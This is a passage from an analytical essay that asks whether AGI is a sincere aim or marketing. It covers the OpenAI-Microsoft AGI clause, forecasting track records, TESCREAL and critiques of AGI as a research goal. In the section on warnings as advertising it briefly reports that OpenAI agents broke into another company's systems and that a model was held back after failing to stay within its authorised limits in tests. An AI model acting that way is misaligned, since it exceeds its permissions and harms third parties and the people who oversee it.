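If he is right about how these investors think, their investments are weak evidence that AGI is likely, because a fund can back an AGI company while believing that it will probably fail. In that case, promoters needn't have fooled anyone, because investors may understand that the bet is a long shot. But the public, including people who live near data centres, didn't choose the bet.

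Belsunces Gonçalves describes venture capital as speculative in money, technology, imagination and ethics. By ethical speculation he means that investors who back projects to protect humanity's future can present themselves as its guardians. He thinks this helps a small group of rich people make decisions that belong to the public. That could be a serious problem even if AGI were certain to arrive, and the certainty might make it worse.

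Other parts of the paper are less careful. He writes that shifting predictions of AGI often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't make the obvious check of comparing the dates of the predictions with those of the funding rounds. He also places a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after a Senate hearing of May 2023, although he dates the letter to 22 March, eight weeks before the hearing.

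A bigger difficulty is that he treats the feasibility of AGI as an open controversy in one place, and in another calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If someone builds AGI in the 2030s, some of what he calls hype will have been a fair forecast. His account can also fit almost anything an executive might say. In his account, near dates create urgency, distant dates avoid accountability, promises of paradise attract money, and warnings of disaster give the speaker authority. This makes it hard to say what would count against his claims, though he criticises the promoters of AGI for making claims that nobody can test.

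Grand promises about AI can fail in public. AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration started in the 1980s. The programme promised new military abilities, drew on fear of Japanese competition, and spent $1 billion of public money. AI Now says everyone now regards it as a failure, even by the goals it set for itself. Having those goals made it possible to see that the programme had failed. The programme also didn't use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", so dropping the phrase would not protect taxpayers from a similar programme.

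### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best documentary evidence for the commercial argument is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which began investing in the company in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025. OpenAI said at the start that it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. A post by the programmer Simon Willison, cited below, collects the wording of this arrangement over the years.

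OpenAI's page on its structure, which VentureBeat quoted, said that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI. The six members of the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. Microsoft could therefore sell OpenAI's technology only while it was "pre-AGI". OpenAI got Microsoft's money but could withhold any technology its board judged to be AGI, and its nonprofit could say that no investor would own the most powerful technology in history.

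The way out also had a commercial use. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw OpenAI's power to declare AGI as leverage over Microsoft, which was said to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. That worry was reasonable, given how loosely OpenAI's charter defines the term.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more exact definition of AGI in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. OpenAI would have achieved AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The figure came from documents OpenAI had given to investors.

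AI Now calls this "straightforwardly commercial logic", and Belsunces Gonçalves says that the companies defined AGI by profits and not by technical milestones. But according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so a hugely profitable system for placing advertisements would not have qualified. The profit condition concerned what the systems were able to earn, not what they had already earned.

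The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's cap on how much its early investors could earn, and was roughly the total they could receive. The clause stopped OpenAI from cutting them off before it had systems that could earn enough to pay them in full. A film studio might similarly promise its director a bonus for a "hit" and define a hit as a film that earns $100 million. That definition wouldn't mean the studio confuses good films with profitable ones.

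Still, the clause undermines OpenAI's account of itself. The charter publicly defined AGI as outperforming humans at most valuable work, but the company had apparently agreed to a second condition that protected its investors. The public learned of this condition about a year later, from a leak. Under the contract, a machine that met the charter's definition but couldn't earn $100 billion would not have counted as AGI.

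The companies changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but didn't name the experts or give the definition they would use. Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue-sharing arrangement. Microsoft (2025) published the same terms on revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have lasted until verification or 2030, whichever came first.

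In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they rewrote the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) summarised the new terms without mentioning AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. They are very probably right that a declaration of AGI would no longer affect the payments. The announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so it leaves open whether a declaration could still affect those.

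| Terms | Who would decide that AGI exists | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI, through its board | Rights to any technology that counts as AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI, but only with systems able to earn about $100 billion for early investors | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue, and access to research methods |
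| April 2026 | The announcement names nobody | Nothing that the announcement mentions |

Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reported that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's sales. Microsoft didn't say how much was shared revenue and how much was payment for cloud services. Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI, down from about 27% a year earlier.

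The history of the clause can be read in two ways. A critic can say that the companies treated AGI as a bargaining chip and dropped it when it got in the way. A defender can say that OpenAI's founders sincerely wanted to keep AGI out of an investor's hands, and that the company gradually gave up this aim as it needed more money. Even the defender's reading reflects poorly on OpenAI, but neither reading requires AGI to be impossible.

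The clause also helps in judging what the two companies said about AGI. While it was in force, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft stood to lose, but OpenAI never made such a declaration. In September 2026, about four months after the clause had apparently ended, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. By then, saying so no longer threatened Microsoft's income. Before April 2026, his lawyers would surely have wanted to review the remark first. The timing may mean nothing, since he was launching a much better model.

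### Executives who dislike the word

If AGI were simply a profitable slogan, we would expect the people who profit from it to like it. By early 2026 many of them had said they didn't. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects their remarks:

- Sam Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had "always disliked" it, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, called it "outdated".
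- Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, described AGI as marketing "hypnosis".
- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AGI as the contract defined it would not arrive "anytime soon", and called declarations of AGI "benchmark hacking".

Gizmodo explains the remarks by saying that LLMs can't reach AGI and the companies are quietly giving up on a promise they can't keep. Helen Toner's view, that the term stopped being useful once systems met some definitions and not others, would also fit the remarks. The companies hardly behaved as if they had given up. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 and planned to spend much of the money on more computing power.

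Amodei and Altman have also used other terms. Amodei writes of "geniuses in a data center", in AI Now's version of the phrase, which few investors would find less exciting than AGI. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that in October 2025 Altman preferred to talk about an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI hoped to have by March 2028. This is still a very large promise, but it is easier to check than "a few thousand days" because it describes a job and has a date. If people at OpenAI are still doing all the research themselves after that date, it will be clear that the company missed its target.

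Nadella's scepticism calls for the same caution as Altman's optimism, because he headed a company that stood to lose exclusive rights and a share of revenue if someone declared AGI. He may well still have been right about benchmarks.

The retreat was only partial. Altman's statement of principles in April 2026 kept AGI in OpenAI's mission, and in September Brockman and Huang were using the word with enthusiasm. A slogan that executives drop when it embarrasses them and pick up again for a launch looks like marketing. It is less clear what this shows about their private expectations, because they could change the word without changing what they expect.

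The idea's age is better evidence against a purely commercial origin. Herbert Simon predicted human-level machines in 1965, Goertzel and Pennachin took up the subject when it was more likely to hurt their careers than to make them money, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that AGI grew out of speculative thought, financial interests and political agendas, but the financial interests mostly came later. Critics can accept this and still say that money explains why the idea is so prominent now. They would probably be right, but money also explains the prominence of weight-loss drugs, which work, so commercial promotion doesn't show that the idea is mistaken.

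### Warnings as advertising

AI companies have spoken publicly about the dangers of AGI, which companies that only wanted to sell it might avoid doing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to coordinate on the speed of its progress and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

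Critics have long answered that a warning about a product's enormous power also advertises that power. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the promoters' claims about what a technology can do and adds alarm. A newspaper that warns that chatbots will soon replace all lawyers is also telling its readers that chatbots can do lawyers' work. Belsunces Gonçalves uses a related phrase, "wishful worries", for imagined threats that draw attention away from present problems.

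AI Now goes further, saying that the people most vocal about existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe) have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It cites a sentence from OpenAI's founding announcement, which said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit or damage society. But in 2015, when OpenAI wrote this, it was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. The sentence may have attracted donors and researchers, but it is a poor example of marketing to customers.

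AI Now's claim is mainly about the effects of warnings, which makes it more plausible, because a sincere warning can still make people curious about the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hanna and Bender mention, wants the whole industry shut down and would accept the bombing of a data centre to enforce it. He is clearly not trying to promote AI companies, but he may have convinced some investors that AI is a very powerful technology. AI Now gives no figures on whether warnings increase investment or use, so the size of the effect is unknown. Warnings also frighten people away and lead to demands for regulation, and any estimate would have to include those effects.

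What a person stands to lose by giving a warning is a better guide to their motive. An executive loses nothing by giving an interview about the end of the world, but a company that holds back a finished model loses sales while its rivals release theirs. OpenAI's decision to hold back its model is therefore fairly good evidence that it thought the model could cause trouble, though the trouble could be quite ordinary. Its agents had already broken into another company's systems that summer, so it had good reason to fear lawsuits over a model that exceeds its instructions, whether or not it expected AGI.

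The motives behind Amodei's essay are harder to judge. A slower pace for everyone would slow Anthropic's growth somewhat, but it might also help the company stay near the front of the field. Outside evaluators would be expensive for a small rival. These are possible motives, but nothing in the proposal shows that they were his. An industry that agreed to slow down would also give up some of the enormous revenue that the critics think talk of AGI is meant to bring in.

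### How much a motive to exaggerate matters

Profiting from a claim doesn't make it false. A company that sells umbrellas has a motive to predict rain, and sometimes it rains.

The motive does make the prediction less useful, and a small calculation shows by how much. Imagine that before hearing from any company you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. An honest laboratory then announces that AGI is near. Laboratories like this one would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

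(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the laboratory needs money and would therefore make the announcement 60% of the time even if AGI were far away, the same calculation gives only 27%. If it would make the announcement equally often whether AGI were near or far, the announcement provides no evidence and your estimate stays at 20%. A motive to exaggerate therefore weakens or removes the announcement's value as evidence for AGI, but it isn't evidence against AGI.

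To put the probability that AGI is near below 20%, a critic has to claim that companies talk about AGI more when it is far away than when it is near. This could be true. AI Now says that the mythology around AGI masks the shallowness of today's models, which suggests that a company with disappointing products has more reason to promote AGI. If companies talked up AGI 90% of the time when it was far away and only 50% of the time when it was near, hearing such talk should lower your estimate from 20% to about 12%. Someone could test this by counting how often executives mention AGI in the months after weak and strong product launches. Brockman's and Huang's remarks came after a strong launch, which is evidence against the claim, but only a single case.

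If we discount the companies' testimony, we need other evidence. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That was a good reason at the time to distrust the most confident executives. But the survey is now old for this field, and it asked about scaling up the approaches that existed then, so it is weaker evidence about methods that companies have added since. Benchmark results that outsiders check, such as ARC Prize's, don't depend on anyone's word in the same way.

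The discount applies to critics too, though on a smaller scale. Hanna and Bender end their article by recommending their own book, *The AI Con*, and AI Now exists to criticise the industry. These interests don't justify dismissing the critics' arguments, because the critics have far less money at stake than Altman and most of what they say rests on public statements that anyone can look up.

### Telling marketing from a profitable conviction

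The best way to tell whether AGI is a sales pitch or a sincere aim that also makes money is to look at what its proponents do when their beliefs and profits conflict, or when they think no customers are listening.

Private behaviour at OpenAI gives some evidence that people there believed in AGI. Hanna and Bender report that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. They offer this as a sign of mysticism, but it also counts against the idea that AGI was purely a sales pitch, because people don't usually direct sales pitches at their colleagues. The chants might still have helped with recruitment and morale, and they don't show that the belief was reasonable.

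The original clause with Microsoft is more ambiguous. OpenAI's decision to reserve AGI for itself looks sincere, because it made the deal less attractive to the investor it most needed. But if OpenAI's leaders had privately thought that AGI would never come, they would have given up nothing by reserving it, and the clause would have made the company sound noble. Microsoft's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. It bargained for rights to post-AGI models, but it may have done so because it expected such models or only because it feared OpenAI would one day declare that it had reached AGI.

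Internal forecasts would be much better evidence. If a company told the public that AGI was two years away while its budget assumed ten years of slow growth in chatbot subscriptions, the critics would have their proof. If the budget made sense only if AGI was coming, the executives would be sincere, though possibly reckless. The share sales could reveal some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in June 2026, but a company has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. It would be worth comparing what each company says about AGI in its prospectus with what its chief executive says on podcasts.

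## The argument that believers in AGI deceive themselves

The chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI suggest that some people there sincerely believed in AGI. If so, they were not selling something they privately dismissed, but the "hallucination" charge could still apply in its literal form, which is that they believe in AGI without good evidence.

Sincere believers were easy to find in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists assumed AI's makers must know best. It argues that the technology giants cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond most of us, so successfully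 "that they now seem to believe this myth themselves".

If so, the charge that proponents are selling AGI no longer conflicts with the charge that they are deluded, because they have come to believe their own sales pitch. This is psychologically plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the way industry people talk. Prospect also argues that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate, not the probabilities. But we can't judge from the framing whether Hubinger's 10% is a reasonable estimate.

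### The comparison with a conspiracy theory

Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) calls AGI a conspiracy theory in its title. Heaven writes that the smarter-than-human machine that can do everything is a myth, a dream "unmoored from reality", and that once readers see this, other parallels with conspiracy thinking are easy to see. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, similarly calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*.

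But every technology is imagined before it is built. In 1895 nobody had made a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane, but working gliders gave people a reason to expect that someone would. Whether the idea of AGI has a basis in reality depends on whether today's systems give a similar reason to expect it. Heaven also describes a machine that can "do it all", which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

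The comparison between belief in AGI and conspiracy theories is weakest on the most distinctive feature of those theories, the secret plot, because AI companies announce what they are trying to build. A critic who thinks that executives knowingly spread a myth for money comes closer to alleging a plot, though that critic can cite a leaked contract as evidence.

The argument works better when applied to believers' feeling that they are among the few who can see what is happening. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in a 2024 essay called *Situational Awareness*, a title that implies most people lack it. Conspiracy theorists talk in much the same way. But climate scientists in the 1980s also knew something important that most people hadn't heard yet. They differed from conspiracy theorists because outsiders could check their claims against temperature records.

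Promises of paradise and warnings of doom also fit the comparison, but people have made both about real technologies. In the 1950s some people expected atomic power to make electricity almost free, and many feared that atomic bombs would end civilisation. Electricity never became that cheap, but the reactors and the bombs were real and the fear was reasonable.

The most important parallel is a belief that survives every disappointment. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the date had been right and that the event had happened in heaven. Unlike Miller's remaining followers, most AI researchers dropped their goal when Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 failed.

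A critic could answer that a minority, including Goertzel, never gave up, and the comparison may fit some of them. To show that it does, the critic would need to identify someone who made a poor excuse for a failed prediction, or who holds a belief they would keep whatever happened.

### Seven ideologies

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they criticise, ask why anyone wants to build AGI in the first place. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper, they studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that seven related ideologies drive the race to AGI, and they call these TESCREAL after the initials. The definitions below follow Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile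 reply:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
- Extropianism holds that we should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmism is, in Brennan's view, nearly the same as extropianism.
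- Rationalism is a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide.
- Effective altruism is a community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres say these ideologies share four properties. First, they have a common ancestry, because twentieth-century eugenicists originally developed transhumanism, and they share members, including Altman and Musk. Second, they expect either utopia or apocalypse. Third, discriminatory attitudes are common among them, which the paper illustrates with a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. Fourth, they have enormous influence, because several billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into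 them.

Gebru and Torres trace the first wave of eugenics to Francis Galton, whose followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters deny any connection with the old attitudes. Gebru and Torres doubt them, but accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold eugenic views.

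Some of this ancestry shows in the term itself, which echoes the *g* factor from IQ testing. But Simon and the other founders of AI wanted human-level machines before most of the seven movements existed, and Gubrud coined the phrase out of fear of war. The movements may explain who later funded AGI and how enthusiastically, but they can't explain where the goal of building it came from.

Only one of the seven, singularitarianism, is mainly a prediction about AI. The others are mostly values or communities, so someone could reject all six and still expect AGI, or accept all six and think it is centuries away. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, raises the good question of what motivates people to try to build AGI, which is separate from whether they will succeed.

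Brennan also objects that the label groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths that AI could prevent. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange. Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would need explained. Torres often treats the assumptions behind the label as a single creed, but in practice people accept some parts and reject others. Brennan mentions people who try to prevent engineered pandemics and also give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

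### What an origin can show

Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for simple laws of planetary motion partly because he thought God had arranged the heavens harmoniously, and astronomers still use the laws he found.

The origins of a belief do matter if they would have produced it whether or not it was true. If Gebru and Torres could show that members of these movements would expect AGI soon whatever the laboratories produced, that expectation would not be evidence that AGI is near. The same is true of a company's announcement that AGI is near, if the company would make it either way. The testimony of people with other backgrounds would still count. *Startups and academics clash*, an AFP report (Barfield, 2025), names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who warn about powerful AI, and both made their reputations in academic research.

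The same argument can be made against the critics. Torres calls the bundle "a new, secular religion", but has also made an apocalyptic prediction, writing that if technology keeps advancing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if". *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' language to early and mid-twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and Christian ideas of a coming golden age. The forum has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Even if the history is right, it doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, just as the link to Galton doesn't show that the forecasters are wrong.

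The optimism of people at AI companies also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require anyone to deceive themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, told AFP that people who think highly of present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that use them. If he is right, agreement inside a laboratory is weaker evidence than it looks, because many people who would have disagreed never applied. University departments probably attract sceptics in the same way, so agreement there is weaker evidence too.

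The writer Adam Becker takes a more promising approach. According to Lawfare, he takes the believers seriously and argues that they are badly wrong. He says that Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge created a loosely shared vision in which technology can cure all ills and people live forever in space, and he argues against it by citing the physical limits on what people can do. Those limits are a strong objection to the idea of turning galaxies into resources, but they have less bearing on whether software can keep a company's accounts.

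Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause human extinction within 30 years. Later in the same essay, however, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Brennan also says that people who worry about AI generally expect the technology well before 2100, so they aren't rearranging their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. This is a fair defence of their reasoning, but it assumes the expectation is sound, which the critics deny.

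A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten used to think that forecasters chose early dates for AGI because they hoped to live to see it, but later decided that the bias had run the other way. The reader now finds it misleading to adjust a forecast by guessing at people's motives instead of looking at their track record.

### What the optimists predicted

By March 2025 Dario Amodei had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (quoted in Barfield). On a demanding definition of AGI, this forecast seems to have been wrong. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick still called Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Amodei's company, only "almost" AGI. But Amodei said only that AGI "could" come that early, which doesn't rule out a later date such as 2040.

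Anthropic has also predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but complains that the forecast was imprecise and came without intermediate predictions that people could check. The post therefore states a more precise version and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood is itself a research group that worries about AI, so people who take AGI seriously do criticise each other's dates.

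The most detailed forecasting record belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI might develop through 2027 and includes many numerical predictions. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the numerical measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 the project put the figure at about 75%.

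At 65% of the scenario's pace, a step it placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in May 2028. At 75%, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. This assumes a steady pace, which the forecasters don't expect, because they think AI will speed up AI research. Still, an error of 8 to 13 months on a two-year forecast is real but modest, and much less serious than seeing evidence that isn't there.

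The results behind this average varied widely. The scenario did badly on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers. The AI Futures Project told a commenter that its figure for early 2025 had been too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about equal to its original estimate for the start of the year. By contrast, one of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the leading laboratory's revenue was ahead of the scenario, and further ahead than at the time of grading.

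These forecasters also change their minds. They follow a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The next update moved the dates slightly earlier again and described improvements to the model behind them. A sceptic can say that only the date changes, never the belief that AGI is coming. That's true so far, but unlike Miller's followers, these forecasters have a model that outsiders can inspect, and they graded themselves at 65%.

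*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay. It finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. Half of the predictions can't be graded after two years, and someone else might have picked a different eight. But the post also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which people with a fixed belief seldom do.

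Crowd forecasts have also moved in both directions. By July 2026, the Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI had slipped to August 2028, which suggests disappointment. By October, the date was only a month earlier than it had been in October 2025.

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Metaculus forecasters' estimate of the time left until weakly general AI fell from two years to eleven months, and their estimate for the stricter version fell from nearly eight years to about four. The common joke that AGI is always the same number of years away therefore no longer describes this group. The shorter estimates don't show that AGI is close, because forecasters can share a mistaken enthusiasm.

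### What the sceptics and experts predicted

People who expected slow progress have also been wrong. The median expert forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, was 14%, but the actual score was 33%.

Experts have sometimes overestimated AI progress too. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, discusses forecasters whose predictions for 2025 were too high. It argues that the group as a whole shouldn't change its views much because of this, though some individuals perhaps should. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the boldest forecasts on benchmarks such as the mathematics test FrontierMath.

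In the spring of 2025, sceptics often pointed out that ordinary people could solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 while leading models scored below 5%. The argument was reasonable at the time, because the puzzles required no special knowledge, but it stopped holding once later models did better. The same thing then happened with ARC-AGI-3, on which the best score rose from 0.50% to at least 62.7% in about six months.

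A sceptic can reply, perhaps correctly, that developers had trained their models on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with the earlier versions. But someone who cites a low score as proof that AGI is far away, and then dismisses a high score on the same test, has a belief that no result on that test could change. If having such a belief is a sign of conspiracy thinking in believers, it is also a sign of it in sceptics.

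Sceptics also hedge their predictions. In February 2025 Yann LeCun told AFP that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". The word "just" makes his prediction hard to disprove, as "could" does with Amodei's. Developers keep adding other methods to their language models, so if one of the resulting systems reached human level, LeCun could say that scaling alone hadn't done it.

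### From test scores to useful work

The best sceptical argument is that high test scores overstate how much AI helps people at work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI for each of their tasks. According to the AI Prophecy Index, a site that collects predictions about AI, the trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks, and AI made the programmers 19% slower.

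The programmers told METR they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the delusion that critics describe. Competent people, working on projects they knew well, saw a benefit that wasn't there. That should worry anyone whose confidence in AGI rests on how useful a chatbot feels. But the study covered only 16 people using early 2025 tools, and their mistake was about their own recent work rather than the future of the technology.

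For this reason, forecasters disagree about how much benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI points out that someone could expect the scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to arrive late, because they think the scores are a poor guide to it. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Neither side has to be deluded about the scores to disagree about how they relate to ordinary work.

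For the same reason, sceptics' misses can't prove the believers right. When experts expected a score of 14% and the result was 33%, they had underestimated progress on difficult programming problems. The score doesn't show how many other abilities a system still lacks, such as remembering last week's work or dropping a bad idea. It also can't show how far away AGI is while people disagree about what AGI would be. The record does rule out the strongest version of the charge, that believers are responding to nothing at all, because progress was real and people who had every reason to be careful often underestimated it.

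Some believers may still believe more than the evidence supports. In late November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* presented this as a response to Levent Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet verified. If that claim persuaded Wang, he should have waited for mathematicians to check the proof. But he also cited future models, which he expects to automate AI research, and that argument doesn't depend on the proof.

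Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon provide a better test than anything said so far. If no such system exists by then, the miss alone won't show that anyone was deluded, and the company's response will matter too. It could explain which assumption failed and revise its estimate accordingly, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did, or it could name a new date with the same confidence and no new reason. The second response would provide the evidence that Heaven's comparison now lacks.

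## Whether AI research should aim at AGI

Even if AGI is a clear idea and the people who expect it are right, it could still be a poor goal for research. "Perfect health" means something too, but a medical school that told every laboratory to work on perfect health would probably achieve less than one that assigned them malaria, strokes and back pain.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* makes a similar case against AGI. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field's work. Sixteen researchers, a few of them at Google or at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote the paper for a major machine learning conference in 2025. They describe six "traps" that keep a field from choosing good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

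### Six traps

The "illusion of consensus" arises because everyone uses the term "AGI", so people assume that they agree on what they are building and don't argue about it. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that AI researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". They object to hiding this disagreement, but not to disagreement itself. People also disagree about what privacy is, and this may be useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology.

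A vague goal also "supercharges" bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. One of their examples is a 2022 paper with "artificial general intelligence" in its title. It credited a model with "imagination" because the model could link particular objects to a wider visual context, but it did not consider whether people do the same when they imagine something. Researchers also tend to explore freely and then present an interesting finding as confirming a hypothesis, which is easier to get away with if nobody stated the hypothesis exactly.

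"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is an example, because the formula looks neutral but someone has to decide that we should want machines to score high on it.

In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal through luck or money rather than merit. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Neural networks came back in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. For AGI, the critics point to OpenAI's charter, which measures success by economic value. A company has obvious reasons to choose that measure, but they may not be good reasons for a whole field.

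"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. A developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions. Gebru and Torres point out that this is hard to do for a system advertised as working in any environment. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors also list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling many kinds of data to producing results that surprise people.

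The remaining trap, "normalized exclusion", is the habit of leaving out people who will live with the technology and experts who know the subject. Money is one cause, because current attempts at AGI depend on enormous scale and even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use. A few companies therefore choose the goals for everyone else.

### Whether a better definition would be enough

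The critics recommend that researchers describe their goals in highly specific language, pursue many goals by many routes, and give more people a say in choosing them, including users, data annotators and experts from other fields. For example, a team might aim for a program that detects sepsis in hospital patients six hours earlier than doctors do now. Nurses could help specify the goal, and it would be clear whether the program met it.

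A defender can reply that AGI only needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors take this seriously. They say that *Levels of AGI* arguably eases the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also concede that they "cannot rule out" a way of keeping AGI as a goal and avoiding the traps. They would still drop it, for three reasons:

- People often want AGI as a goal because it gives the field one large unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
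- "Intelligence" and "generality" sound good for every purpose. However careful researchers are, other people can project paradise or disaster onto AGI to support their demands for power and money.
- If the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, whose needs people lose sight of when they chase AGI.

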